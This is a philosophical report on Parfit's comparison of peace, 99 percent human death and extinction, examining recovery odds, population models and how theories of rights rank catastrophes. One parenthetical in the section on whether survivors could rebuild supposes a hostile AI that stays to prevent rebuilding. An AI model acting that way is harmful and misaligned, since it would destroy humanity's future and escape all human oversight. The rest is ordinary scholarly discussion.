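# Peace, 99 percent death and human extinction: Parfit's comparison as a test for theories of rights

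## What did Parfit claim about peace, near-extinction and extinction?

Derek Parfit (1942–2017) was a British moral philosopher at All Souls College, Oxford. His 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* is about rationality, personal identity and future generations. At the end of its concluding chapter (pages 453 and 454), he compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills all of them. Parfit held that the difference between the second and third outcomes is far greater than the difference between the first and second.

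The comparison helped to start a field. According to Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, the write-up of a podcast interview with a Cambridge researcher, Parfit's writing motivated the modern movement concerned with existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's long-term potential. Parfit does not discuss rights in the passage, but his comparison is also a problem for moral theories in which the central wrong is violating somebody's rights. A war that kills 99 percent of humanity kills nearly everyone who has rights to violate, so someone who ranks catastrophes by those violations will find the last 1 percent a small addition. They will have to conclude either that Parfit was mistaken or that counting rights violations leaves something out.

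### Two differences

Parfit assumed readers would agree that a war that kills 99 percent of people is worse than peace, and that a war that kills everyone is worse still. He asked which of these two differences is greater. He thought most people would pick the difference between peace and the 99 percent war, but he believed the difference between that war and extinction is "very much greater". He cited no evidence about what most people think, and psychologists didn't put the question to the public until decades later.

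In this report, "near-extinction" means a catastrophe that kills almost everyone but leaves survivors. The death toll is 99 percent unless another share is given. The "first difference" is how much worse the death of 99 percent of humanity is than peace. The "second difference" is how much worse the death of everyone is than the death of 99 percent.

The number of people alive, N, is about 8.3 billion. *The Changing Global Population Landscape* (2026), from the Japanese government research institute JIRCAS, gives this figure for July 2026, citing United Nations data. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) lists UN projections of 8,300,678,395 for 1 July 2026 and 8,335,111,500 for 1 January 2027. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a slightly lower estimate of 8.2 billion, which would reduce every figure below by about 1 percent without changing their ratios.

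| Outcome | Deaths | Survivors | Deaths added by this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 0 | 8.3 billion | none |
| Near-extinction | 8.217 billion | 83 million | 8.217 billion |
| Extinction | 8.3 billion | 0 | 83 million |

If peace has a badness of 0 and every death adds the same amount, near-extinction can be scored at 99 and extinction at 100. The first difference, between peace and near-extinction, is then 99, and the second, between near-extinction and extinction, is 1. If extinction is scored at 10,000 instead, the order of the three outcomes stays the same, but the second difference becomes 9,901, about a hundred times the first. The units are arbitrary, since doubling every number would change no one's view, so the whole dispute is about the ratio between the two differences. A higher number for extinction doesn't make near-extinction any less terrible, because near-extinction stays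 at 99 on both scales.

Two people who held these two scales would agree about which of any two outcomes is worse, but they would disagree about some choices that change the chances of those outcomes. Suppose a government can pay for one of two programmes. The first lowers the chance of a near-extinction war by one percentage point and raises the chance of peace by the same amount. The second does nothing to prevent war, but its shelters and food stores lower by ten percentage points the chance that a war kills the last 1 percent too. On the first scale, prevention is worth 0.99 and the shelters 0.1. On the second, prevention is still worth 0.99, but the shelters are worth 990.1. Both people rank the outcomes in the same order, so that order cannot settle which programme to choose.

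### Parfit's argument from the length of history

Parfit based his answer on how long civilization could last. He wrote that the Earth will remain inhabitable for at least another billion years, and that civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If humanity survives, civilized history so far may be only a tiny fraction of the whole, and extinction would prevent the rest. He compared this whole possible history to a day, of which only a fraction of a second has passed. The comparison is accurate, since 5,000 years is 1/200,000 of a billion years, and the same fraction of a day is about 0.43 seconds.

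This separates extinction from near-extinction only if the survivors of near-extinction go on to have the long history. Parfit's wording is cautious (the difference "may" be that between the fraction and all the rest), but he does not state this condition. Hear This Idea does, by asking readers to suppose that the remaining 1 percent (83 million people today) eventually rebuild civilization. If they died out within a few generations, near-extinction would just be a slower extinction, and most of the second difference would disappear.

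Parfit named two groups who would accept his ranking. The first is classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total happiness minus suffering. He cited the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's claim that destroying mankind would be "by far the greatest of all conceivable crimes". Classical utilitarians consider the crime so great because it would prevent nearly all the happiness there could ever have been.

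The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness. Its members care about what Sidgwick called ideal goods, which Parfit listed as the sciences, the arts and moral progress, meaning the advance towards a wholly just worldwide community. He argued that extinction would prevent what matters most on this view, because the highest achievements of these kinds would come in future centuries. Rejecting utilitarianism is therefore not enough to answer Parfit. The ideal goods argument also doesn't require the future to hold a great many happy lives, as the utilitarian one does, since a much smaller population could still produce the art and the science.

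Parfit's favourite example was ethics. He thought that few people before the twentieth century had made non-religious ethics their life's work, and that many people had studied it systematically only since about 1960, so progress there could be greater than in any other field. Simon Coghlan, in *What's The Worst That Could Happen?* (2014), takes this to be Parfit's main reason for thinking the second difference so great. That reading fits the closing section's theme that the history of ethics may be just beginning. But Parfit based the ranking on the length of the future, gave the utilitarian case first, and brought in ethics as the field with the most room to grow. Coghlan himself thinks the position is stronger when it covers all human achievement, including literature, law and medicine.

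In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, an essay on which Parfit gave comments, Jefferson McMahan tested how far the sum of happiness alone can explain why extinction would be so bad. He compared the choice between extinction and survival with a choice between living only on Earth and living on Earth and a second planet. If settling the second planet would roughly double the number of future people, at the same quality of life, then failing to settle it would deny life to about as many people as extinction would, yet hardly anyone thinks it as bad. McMahan concluded that the benefit of being alive, which he does count as a moral reason, cannot fully explain why extinction seems so terrible. He added that extinction would end the development of human culture, and that the prospect of it would make the lives of people already here much less meaningful. A determined utilitarian can reply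 that our reaction to the empty planet is mistaken, but for everyone else the comparison supports the view of Parfit's second group.

Not all the other reasons to dread extinction support Parfit's ranking. Hear This Idea mentions the billions of present lives that extinction would cut short, but near-extinction would cut short 99 percent of them too, so this reason mostly adds to the first difference. The same write-up suggests that we owe something to our ancestors, who worked in the trust that later generations would carry on what they had begun. This would add to the second difference, and unlike Parfit's two reasons, it concerns something owed to particular people, though they are dead.

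Parfit did not derive his ranking from a finished theory. Two pages earlier he had admitted failing to find Theory X, his name for the principle that should govern choices affecting who will exist. He was not as confident in any general account of what we owe to future people as he was that extinction would be very much worse than near-extinction.

### The nuclear debate of the early 1980s

Jonathan Schell had separated the death of the species from the deaths of its members two years before Parfit, in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), a book on the consequences of nuclear war. Schell imagined two catastrophes. In the first, a nuclear war kills most people but leaves a few million on a habitable planet, and the species perhaps one day regains its former numbers. In the second, a substance released into the environment sterilizes everyone but does no other harm, so nobody dies early and the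 population gradually falls to zero. Parfit's third outcome combines the two losses, so he needed his second outcome to tell them apart. Schell's cases present each loss separately, and Schell called the loss of all future generations "in a sense even huger" than the deaths of everyone alive.

Schell also went further than Parfit. He wrote that the stake in extinction is, humanly speaking, infinite, and that because "a fraction of infinity is still infinity", we must treat the mere possibility of extinction as though it were a certainty. On that reasoning, the slightest chance of extinction outweighs any finite good. Parfit's second difference is finite, because a billion years is finite, so one can ask how large it is and what would reduce it.

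In the spring of 1983, McMahan wrote that most scientists seemed to think a nuclear war was unlikely to cause human extinction. The astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) reported in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* that estimates of the immediate deaths in a major exchange ranged from several hundred million to 1.1 billion. The world then had about 4.7 billion people, so even the highest estimate was under a quarter of humanity, far short of Parfit's 99 percent. Sagan wrote that some policymakers had dismissed warnings of extinction such as Schell's as alarmist or irrelevant.

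That autumn Sagan and his colleagues announced findings that soon became known as nuclear winter. They found that smoke from burning cities and dust from the explosions would block sunlight and cause severe, prolonged cold. The smoke and dust would cross the equator within weeks, so countries far from the fighting would suffer too. McMahan added a note to his essay saying that scientists now thought extinction much more probable than anyone had suspected. Parfit's book came out the next year.

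Sagan also argued that counting only the people killed by such a war "conceals its full impact". He was replying to people who saw the step from the older estimates to the death of everyone as one more order of magnitude. Sagan would include the generations who would never be born, which he estimated at some 500 trillion people. He also listed culture and science among the losses, so he had already combined the concerns of both of Parfit's groups.

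### Rights and people who never live

None of these writers rested the special badness of extinction on anyone's rights. An ordinary case helps show why that would be hard. Maria lends Tom her car, and he promises to return it by Friday. He now owes her a duty to do so. If he keeps the car, he wrongs Maria but not the neighbour who was hoping for a lift. Maria has a claim-right, which is a claim one person has on others who owe that person a duty. Breaking the duty violates the right and wrongs the person who holds it. The right not to be killed works the same way, except that everyone owes the duty without having promised anything.

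Many acts seem wrong without wronging anyone in this sense. One of Coghlan's examples is destroying a great Rembrandt, which would be very wrong even though the painting is not a victim.

Each of the 8.217 billion people who die in the first step, from peace to 99 percent death, has a right not to be killed, and whoever starts the war breaks a duty to every one of them. The second step, to extinction, adds 83 million victims of the same kind. It also takes away the happiness and discovery of the next billion years, which would have come in the lives of people who now will never be born. Someone who never exists seems to hold no claims, and if so, nobody owes that person a duty or wrongs them. The loss that makes the second difference so great for Parfit would then have no right-holder. A theory built on claim-rights can match his ranking only if it finds a claim that he did not mention or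 gives weight to something besides claims.

The complaints of the living help little here, as Schell's example of a sterilized world shows. A defender of rights can say more against it than Schell allowed, because sterilizing people without their consent violates a right of each of them. With today's population, that would be 8.3 billion violations. But no victim's complaint would be weaker if the sterilizing substance had missed a few million people and humanity had survived.

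One could also value the existence of beings who have rights. Coghlan comes close to this when he suggests that human beings can be wronged more deeply than other creatures, and that this makes a world with them in it richer. Human extinction would then be a great loss, but not a further violation of anyone's rights.

McMahan accepted that failing to bring people into existence violates no one's rights. But he thought there may be other kinds of moral reasons to ensure that future people exist. To rule those out, one would have to hold that an act cannot be wrong unless it violates a right, a claim he called absurd.

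## When is the second difference the greater one?

Parfit's claim depends on the number of people alive (N, as before), the number who will live in the future if humanity survives (F), and the chance that the survivors of near-extinction recover and go on to have that same future (r). Suppose for now that peace is certain to bring that future, and that each death and each lost future life counts as one unit of badness. A "future-weighted view" is any view on which the lives or achievements lost from the future add to how bad extinction is, and this way of counting is the simplest example.

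### The break-even condition

Near-extinction kills 0.99N people and leaves a chance of 1 − r that the survivors never recover, so the expected loss of future lives is (1 − r)F. Extinction also kills the remaining 0.01N people and eliminates the rF future lives still expected after near-extinction.

- First difference: 0.99N + (1 − r)F
- Second difference: 0.01N + rF

The second is greater when (2r − 1)F exceeds 0.98N, which is about 8.1 billion today.

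If recovery is certain, r is 1 and F need only exceed 8.1 billion. At the 2022 rate of around 140 million births a year (Geruso and Spears 2023, *With a Whimper*), that many people are born in 58 years.

Sagan's 1983 estimate of 500 trillion future people is far above the threshold. He assumed a constant population, lives of about 100 years, and a future of ten million years, which he gave as typical for a successful species. That amounts to 100,000 successive lifetimes for a population of roughly 5 billion. He concluded that the stakes are a million times greater in extinction than in a nuclear war that kills hundreds of millions. The comparison depends on humanity recovering from the smaller war, which is plausible after hundreds of millions of deaths but much less obvious after the deaths of 99 percent of people.

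If F is 500 trillion, the second difference is greater when r exceeds 0.500008. The 8 billion deaths barely raise the threshold above 0.5, because the future lives outnumber them by about 60,000 to one, so the answer depends almost entirely on whether recovery is more likely than not. For a very large F, the second difference is about r/(1 − r) times the first, or nine times as large when r = 0.9.

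| Future lives (F) | r must exceed | Second ÷ first, r = 0.6 | Second ÷ first, r = 0.9 | Second ÷ first, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 0.64 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 8.3 trillion | 0.5005 | 1.5 | 8.9 | 1,010 |
| 500 trillion | 0.500008 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 61,000 |

Parfit wrote that the second difference is "very much greater", so r must be well above one half. For the second difference to be ten times the first, r must be at least 0.91, and for a hundred times, 0.99. A longer future cannot make up for poor prospects of recovery. At r = 0.2 and a vast F, the first difference is four times the second, because near-extinction has already destroyed most of the future. Someone who cares mainly about future lives would then agree with someone who counts only deaths that the first difference is greater, though for a different reason.

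### Could 1 percent of humanity rebuild?

The survivors would first have to avoid dying out, and their descendants would then have to rebuild something like modern civilization. Researchers are much more confident about the first step than the second.

Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied civilizational collapse, thinks extinction "fairly unlikely" within a generation even if a catastrophe kills 99.99 percent of people, wrecks infrastructure and cools the climate for years. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not only once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. She argues that leftover food and goods would give people time to learn to farm and fish, and that scattered groups would rarely all fail at once. In one of her illustrations, 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000. Even if each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out, the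 chance that they all do is about 1 in 3,000.

Parfit's case leaves 83 million people, ten times as many. Even if they were split into groups of 100,000, each with the same 99 percent chance of failing, the chance that all 830 groups would fail is about 1 in 4,200. But this calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent, as Rodriguez notes, and a nuclear winter would strike many of them in the same years. The biologists Sagan quoted in 1983 thought extinction "cannot be excluded".

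Rebuilding is harder to judge. Jehn (2024) reviewed research on past societies and estimated that getting from hunting and gathering to a modern economy would take around 5,000 years under favourable conditions, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Whether the descendants get there at all matters more than the delay, since 5,000 years is only 0.05 percent of Sagan's ten million. Jehn guesses that they would probably return to pre-industrial levels if the catastrophe hadn't completely broken the Earth, and calls anything further "quite uncertain". Many societies became complex states independently, but industrialization arguably began only once, in Britain, and people have since used up much of the easily reached coal and metal.

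It is unclear how much we can infer from a single industrial revolution. In a draft from 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez points out that Britain's methods spread so quickly through a connected world that nobody else had time to invent them separately. Some historians also think that the Roman Empire and Song China came close to industrializing. She put the odds of recovering technological civilization between 97 and 99.99 percent. She got that range by comparing how long rebuilding might take with how often natural disasters would be expected to wipe out humanity, so it leaves out the possibility that people survive but never industrialize. When she published the draft more than two years later, she warned that parts of it were probably substantially wrong. She had come to think permanent stagnation was more likely, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands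 of years.

The video channel A Happier World, summarizing a chapter by the philosopher William MacAskill, also expects humanity to recover from 99 percent death. The survivors would still have machines, books and skilled people, so they would be well ahead of the similar number of people alive in 2500 BC. The channel's main worry is that without coal, a population of 80 million would find it extremely hard to industrialize.

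A high r also requires the population to grow back. If 83 million people live on for ever without increasing, humanity survives but loses 99 percent of its future lives. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, tested Parfit's comparison against three economic models of how many children people have:

- In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. After a catastrophe each survivor has more land, becomes richer and has more children, until the population is back at its old level.
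- In the social determinants model, norms about family size decide the matter. Survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway, so the gap never closes.
- In the Barro-Becker model, parents weigh children against consumption. Scarce labour raises wages, which makes time spent on children more costly and can push births down further. With standard parameter values, the model makes the long-run loss proportionally larger than the initial one whenever more than about 13 percent of people die. Alexandrie and Eden advise against reading much into that figure.

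Only the first model guarantees recovery. They add that a war may destroy factories and cities in the same proportion as people. Wages and wealth per head then stay the same, so people have no economic reason to change the size of their families, and the population stays smaller permanently. In Parfit's war, survivors would then keep 1 percent of the future. If r is the share they keep, r is 0.01, and the first difference is 99 times the second. Counting deaths alone gives the same ratio.

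That result depends on what happens to the land. In a later summary, Alexandrie specifies that it holds if the catastrophe also destroys natural resources in the same proportion. A nuclear war would damage farmland, but it is hard to see how it could permanently remove 99 percent of it. Economists consider the Malthusian model a poor guide to modern families, who have had fewer children as they grew richer, but it may better fit survivors who had fallen back on subsistence farming. Even at 0.1 percent growth a year, 83 million people would become 8.3 billion in about 4,600 years. However, *Population After a Catastrophe*, a report that also compares three models of population growth, finds full recovery unlikely.

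Preparation could change the odds of recovery. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), a modelling study of collapse and recovery, treats the extent and speed of recovery as things people can improve in advance, for instance by storing essential knowledge about farming, medicine and power generation.

On this evidence, it seems reasonable to put r above one half for a single catastrophe that leaves 83 million people and a usable climate, but not as high as 0.99. (This estimate doesn't cover a hostile AI that stays to prevent rebuilding.) Parfit's claim that the second difference is greater therefore looks more secure than his claim that it is "very much greater".

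### Would peace bring a long future?

The calculation so far assumes that peace makes the long future certain. If peace leads to that future only with probability p, and the survivors' chance of reaching it is rp, then pF replaces F in the condition. With Sagan's figure and r at 0.9, p could fall to about 1 in 49,000 before the second difference stopped being the greater one.

The expected number of future people may be lower still. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad shows how much a constant risk of extinction reduces the expected value of the future. At a risk of 20 percent per century, the future is worth only four times as much as one century of human life. At 0.1 percent, it is worth nearly a thousand times as much. With 8.3 billion lives per century, that means about 33 billion and 8.3 trillion future people. At the 20 percent risk, the chance of recovery,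 r, must exceed 0.62 for the second difference to be greater, and even certain recovery makes it only four times the first.

Far larger estimates depend on the risk falling. Hear This Idea reports one by the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who gave humanity at least a 1 percent chance of surviving another billion years and, if it does, at least a 1 percent chance of reaching 100 trillion. Multiplied together, these give an expected future of 10 billion years. But a 1 percent chance of lasting a billion years requires the average risk per century to be below about 1 in 2 million. People who believe in a "time of perils" expect such a drop, because they think humanity will be fairly safe once it learns to manage its dangerous new technologies. If the risk is 20 percent for three centuries and 0.1 percent after that, the expected future is about 513 centuries, compared with four if the risk stays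 at 20 percent. Thorstad finds the time of perils hypothesis poorly supported. Someone who thinks the present is very dangerous therefore needs a reason to expect safety later before relying on a vast future.

The future could also be small without any catastrophe. Geruso and Spears calculated that if the whole world settled at the American birth rate of 2020, 1.66 children per woman, fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born. They don't predict that exact rate, and they admit that there is something silly about following the decline down to the last couple. But they cite a forecast that gives a 90 percent chance of global birth rates too low to sustain the population until 2300, and they found no country where the birth rate had fallen that low and then returned lastingly to a level that prevents decline. With F at 30 billion, r must exceed 0.64 for the second difference to be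 greater. If recovery is certain, the second difference is 3.7 times the first.

### What is a future life worth?

Counting a lost future life as equal to a death assumes that adding a good life makes the world better. Alexandrie and Eden call the strong form of this premise generalized totalism, which holds that every good life adds the same amount of value, no matter when someone lives it. They grant it for the sake of argument and note that others dispute it.

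Suppose instead that a lost future life counts for a fraction w of a death. The condition becomes (2r − 1)pwF > 0.98N, so lowering w has the same effect as lowering p. With Sagan's 500 trillion and p at 1, the threshold for r is only 0.51 even when w is one thousandth. If w is zero, only the deaths count, and the first difference is 99 times the second. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, an essay on how much the deaths alone would matter, describes the view that making happy people has either no value or much less value than making people happy. Those two versions can give opposite answers to Parfit's comparison, because even a small positive w can make the second difference greater. Someone who thinks that people who never exist cannot lose anything will probably set w at zero, but could still value those people's lives for some other reason.

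The future lives must also be good on balance. If they would be bad, w is negative, and a large enough F makes the second difference negative too, so extinction would be better than near-extinction. Hear This Idea gives reasons for hope: over the past century life satisfaction has risen and child labour and mortality have fallen, and technology might one day eliminate much suffering. However, a century of improvement is only weak evidence about the next ten million years.

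Quality of life after recovery may differ from quality of life after peace. In a comment on the Happier World video, the researcher Haydn Belfield argued that collapse without recovery is unlikely, and that the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world, since they might be much worse than ours. A lower quality of life after recovery affects the ranking more than a general discount on future lives does, because it reduces the value of survival only after near-extinction. If lives in the recovered world were half as good, a 90 percent chance of recovery would preserve only 45 percent of the future's value, and the first difference would be the greater one.

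### The argument from knowledge and art

Parfit's second group judges the loss by the highest achievements in science, art and moral progress rather than by adding up lives. If the survivors recover, near-extinction would mostly postpone those achievements, while extinction would prevent them. On this view, the last 1 percent of deaths is therefore the greater loss, whether or not adding good lives makes the world better.

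If the population stayed at 83 million, 99 percent of future lives would be lost, but people might, given time, still make most of the same discoveries. Ethics, Parfit's favourite example, needs neither coal nor a large workforce. Other fields might do worse, because much of science depends on a complex modern economy, which Geruso and Spears argue a much smaller population might be unable to sustain.

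The length of the future also matters less here than in a count of lives. People need to discover a law of physics only once, so a billion years may not bring a thousand times as much discovery as a million. Even the four centuries expected in Thorstad's riskier world might include a great deal of it. Recovery is still essential, because if the survivors' descendants farmed for ten million years and never took up science again, near-extinction would already have ended much of what this group cares about. The first difference would then be greater for this group as well.

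One life can count the same as another, but the argument has no obvious way to weigh deaths against discoveries. Even if recovery is certain, the condition requires that everything humanity has yet to discover and create matters more than 8.1 billion deaths. Parfit's second group would accept that. Others who love science may still find the claim monstrous. Some of that reaction may come from imagining somebody killing billions of people to preserve physics. The claim is only about which loss is worse, and one can accept it while denying that anyone may kill to prevent the greater loss.

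## How can a theory of rights rank outcomes at all?

A defender of rights may refuse to answer Parfit's question. Parfit asked how bad three outcomes are, whereas a theory of rights is about how people may treat one another. People's right not to be killed is enough to make it wrong for a general to launch the missiles, but it doesn't determine how bad the world would be after the launch.

Several philosophers have argued that morality is not mainly about producing good outcomes. Christine Korsgaard (1993) complained that moral philosophers still hold "the view that the business of morality is to bring something about". In *On Defending Deontology*, McNaughton and Rawling offer a traditional defence of deontology, the family of theories on which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. The leading idea of this defence is that the right is independent of the good. If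 so, we can know that it was wrong to cause an outcome without knowing how bad the outcome is, and testing a theory of rights by its ranking of outcomes begs the question against it.

Parfit wrote about outcomes, but he also cited Sidgwick's claim about the greatest of all crimes. A rights theorist would look at what the killers did to their victims rather than at the happiness they prevented, but would still compare crimes. Killing someone is worse than stealing their car, and killing ten people is worse than killing one. Theories of rights can therefore rank wrongs by how serious they are, so the objection has to be that comparing wrongs differs from comparing outcomes.

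### Constraints and the minimising of violations

Robert Nozick (1938–2002), an American philosopher, explained the difference in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The rights in his theory are negative claim-rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, they concern what people may not do to someone rather than what they must do for someone.

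On pages 28 to 30, Nozick described two ways to give such rights a central place. One is to aim for as few violations as possible, weighted by seriousness. He called this a "utilitarianism of rights" because it works like utilitarianism with violations in place of happiness. The other, which he defended, is to treat each right as a constraint, meaning a limit on what an agent may do to someone, even when crossing that limit would prevent more violations by others.

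Minimising rights violations can conflict with respecting constraints, as a case in lecture notes from Pomona College shows. Unless a town sheriff executes one innocent person, a riot will break out and kill ten innocent people. Someone who wants to minimise violations will tell him to execute the prisoner, since one violation is fewer than ten. Someone who believes in constraints will say that he must not, because he has a duty not to kill the prisoner, and the rioters' crimes would be theirs and not his. An absolute constraint would also forbid a minister to have one innocent person killed, even to avert a war that would kill 99 percent of humanity.

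Nozick knew that this can look irrational, because if violations are so terrible, it seems we should aim for fewer of them. *Doing, Allowing, and Disabling*ggrants that it may make sense to let rights trump utilities, but says that rights should not trump equivalent rights. Nozick answered that people are separate. Each has only one life, and no larger social being gains when we sacrifice one person for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a utilitarian doesn't have to believe in a social being, only that it is rational to reduce losses wherever they fall. Steuwer (2023), in *Constraints, you, and your victims*, appeals instead to the relation between an agent and the agent's would-be victims. The sheriff would be the killer of the prisoner but not of the ten.

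Nozick's answer may also rule out too much. He wrote that "there is no moral outweighing of one of our lives by others". If losses never add up across people, the sheriff has no excuse for killing the prisoner, but we also have no basis for saying that ten deaths are worse than one. A war that kills billions would then be no worse than a single murder. Few defenders of rights would want to say that, and they don't have to. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism (2011)* accuses Nozick of sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely" in this part of the book. The separateness of persons could limit what we may do for the sake of the total without making the total irrelevant. Suppose two riots were about to start, one threatening ten people and the other threatening one, and the sheriff could calm either just by turning up. Going to either would violate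 no constraint, and surely he should go to the one threatening ten.

In a footnote, Nozick also left open whether people may cross constraints to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". Moderate deontologists think they may. On their view, as David Brink (2023) describes it, rights are defeasible, meaning that a right counts against an act but can be defeated by stronger considerations. Moderates can't refuse Parfit's question so easily, because they need to know how much is at stake before they can tell whether people may cross a constraint.

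Suppose someone may kill one innocent person only if this prevents a loss at least as bad as 1,000 deaths. Preventing a war that would kill 99 percent of people saves 8.217 billion lives, so it could justify killing up to about 8.2 million people. Reducing extinction to 99 percent death saves 83 million, which could justify killing up to 83,000 if only deaths count. But a moderate who agrees with Parfit that the difference between 99 percent death and extinction is greater than the difference between peace and 99 percent death would have to raise this second limit above 8.2 million. It is alarming to permit that many killings for the sake of people who don't exist yet. A moderate could avoid this by holding that only other people's claims can defeat a right, so that the lost future never raises the limit, however bad its loss may be.

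### Sen's goal rights

In "Rights and Agency" (1982), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen looked for a position between constraints and utilitarianism. He proposed counting the fulfilment of rights among the goals by which we judge outcomes, and choosing acts partly by their effects on those goals. He called this a goal rights system.

In one of Sen's examples, a racist gang plans to beat up a shopkeeper named Ali. Ali's friend Donna hears of the plan but doesn't know where the attack will happen, and the police don't believe her. She can find out in time to warn Ali only by breaking into Charles's room. If rights are only constraints, Donna must respect Charles's privacy, and Ali's right not to be beaten gives her no duty to do anything. Sen objected that if it matters morally that nobody beats Ali up, it should matter to Donna as well as to the gang, and she can weigh it against the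 lesser violation of Charles's privacy.

A goal rights system therefore does rank outcomes. It differs from a utilitarianism of rights because rights are only some of its goals. Someone using it could also care about well-being, or about art and science, although Sen (2004) warns that anyone who combines rights with well-being must deal with some problems of consistency. Such a person could accept Parfit's ranking, holding that a war that kills 99 percent of people is terrible mainly because of the violations, and that extinction is far worse because of the lost future. But unless the loss of the future violates somebody's right, rights would contribute very little to the judgement that extinction is far worse.

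Sen also allowed the ranking to depend on who is judging. The sheriff could rank the outcome in which he kills one person below the outcome in which rioters kill ten, while a visitor to the town could rank them the other way round. Each would then aim at the outcome they rank highest, and the sheriff would still refuse to kill. In *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, Douglas Portmore argues that constraints fit better into a theory of this kind, where the rightness of acts depends on how outcomes rank, than into the usual theory of side constraints.

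If Portmore is right, a believer in constraints can rank outcomes, but there may be a separate ranking for each agent. Parfit's question would then be incomplete until we know who is asking. That matters less for his comparison than for the sheriff, because most people who think about nuclear war are not deciding whether to start one and so can take the visitor's position.

Not everyone accepts the move to outcomes. In *Sen and Consequentialism*, Scanlon (2001) wrote that he agreed with Sen on many topics but that Sen was "much more attracted to consequentialism than I am".

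### Three translations of the question

A rights theorist who is willing to answer Parfit has at least three questions to choose from, and the choice affects the answer.

The simplest way for a theory of rights to rank outcomes is to count the violations of living people's rights in each one, weighted by seriousness. This "counting view" assumes that violations add up across people, so that a thousand killings are a thousand times as bad as one. It also assumes that an outcome is bad only to the extent that somebody has wronged somebody else. Nearly all the killings happen in the step from peace to 99 percent death, so on the counting view that step is much worse than the step from 99 percent death to extinction.

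Nozick pointed out a problem with the second assumption. A person alone on a desert island would suffer no rights violations, yet many of us would rather live in a good society where people sometimes violate our rights. So we don't treat the absence of violations as all that matters. This is important for extinction, because a world without people would have no violations either.

A theorist who objects to adding across people could ask whose complaint is strongest. Scanlon does roughly this in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), where he tests a principle by the objections that individuals could raise against it, taken one person at a time. On this approach, we can compare the strength of complaints but should not add up many small ones to outweigh a large one.

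Once the war is over, each victim has the same complaint whether it killed 99 percent of people or everyone: somebody killed them. The strongest complaint is equally strong in both cases, so the second difference, between near-extinction and extinction, is zero. But a single murder produces an equally strong complaint, so by this measure near-extinction is no worse than one murder. The theorist can let numbers break ties between equal complaints. This restores the right order (extinction is worst, then near-extinction, then one murder) but does not determine how far apart the outcomes are, which is what Parfit asked.

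Complaints made before the war can differ in strength. Suppose nobody knows who will survive and everyone runs the same risk. Going from peace to a war that kills 99 percent of people raises each person's chance of dying in the war from 0 to 99 percent, and going from there to extinction raises it by 1 more percentage point. If the strength of a complaint is proportional to the added risk, each person's complaint about the first step is 99 times as strong as their complaint about the second. Counting deaths gives the same ratio, but this method reaches it without adding anything up across people.

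But suppose everyone knows in advance that the 99 percent war will spare one country with 83 million inhabitants. Its people face no risk of death in the first step and certain death in the second. Their complaint about the second step is as strong as anyone else's about the first, so the two differences are equal. This way of comparing complaints can therefore give a ratio of 99 to 1, a tie, or a second difference of zero, depending on when people complain and what they know. It is hard to believe that the badness of extinction depends on these things, though it may be more plausible that what people can justify to one another depends on them.

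The other possibility is to ask which event a bystander has more reason to prevent. Suppose two distant planets, each with 8.3 billion people, are on the brink of war, and a bystander can send a message to only one of them. If she sends it to the first, she prevents a war that would have killed 99 percent of its people. If she sends it to the second, she stops only the final strike of a war that would have killed everyone, and 83 million survive. Her choice depends on which of Parfit's two differences is greater.

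The bystander will kill nobody whichever message she sends, so Steuwer's relation between an agent and her victims doesn't count against sending either one. But the question does assume that people have reasons to prevent wrongs that others would commit, and that some of these reasons are stronger than others. Sen accepts this, since he describes rights as claims on others who are "in a position to make a difference". Nozick's negative rights are less helpful because they leave the bystander free to send either message or neither.

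This is the closest of the three to Parfit's question, but the least informative about rights. The bystander may choose the second planet because its survivors could have a billion years ahead of them. That would show what she cares about, which might include many things besides rights. To test a theory of rights, we have to ask which of her reasons the theory can explain.

### War, asteroids and failure to rescue

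Both of Parfit's catastrophes are wars. If an asteroid caused them instead, his ranking would stay the same, because humanity would lose the same future. The counting view would give a very different result, because an asteroid has no duties and so can't violate anyone's rights.

| Event | Violations of the right not to be killed | Violations of a right to be rescued, if there is one |
|---|---|---|
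| One murder | 1 | 0 |
| A war that kills everyone | 8.3 billion | 0 |
| An asteroid that nobody could stop | 0 | 0 |
| An asteroid that governments could easily have stopped | 0 | 8.3 billion |

(The table leaves out any failure by third parties to prevent the murder or the war.)

If outcomes are ranked only by the number of rights violations, a single murder is worse than the end of humanity by an unstoppable asteroid. This ranking does no practical harm while nobody can prevent the impact, but it is still an odd thing to believe about the end of humanity. It does matter in practice once governments can deflect the asteroid. If all rights are negative, the count stays at zero even when governments could have saved everyone and chose not to. Nozick's minimal state has a related difficulty, because it limits itself to protecting people's rights. It could tax them to pay for a defence against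 missiles, but it is hard to see how it could do the same for asteroids.

Sen's broader account avoids some of this. He thinks people can have human rights both to freedom from assault and to necessary medical care. To qualify, a freedom must be important enough, and other people must be able to do something about it. Rescue from an asteroid would seem to meet both conditions once a deflection mission is feasible. If nobody could help, there would still be no violation.

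He also distinguishes the process aspect of freedom from the opportunity aspect. In his example, Rima has decided to go out for the evening. If the authorities order her to go out, they violate her freedom even though she does what she would have chosen. The wrong lies mainly in the process. An asteroid takes away every opportunity people have without anyone forcing them to do anything, while a nuclear war destroys opportunities through a wrongful process. A theorist who counts both lost opportunities and wrongful processes can therefore treat the asteroid as a disaster and the war as something worse.

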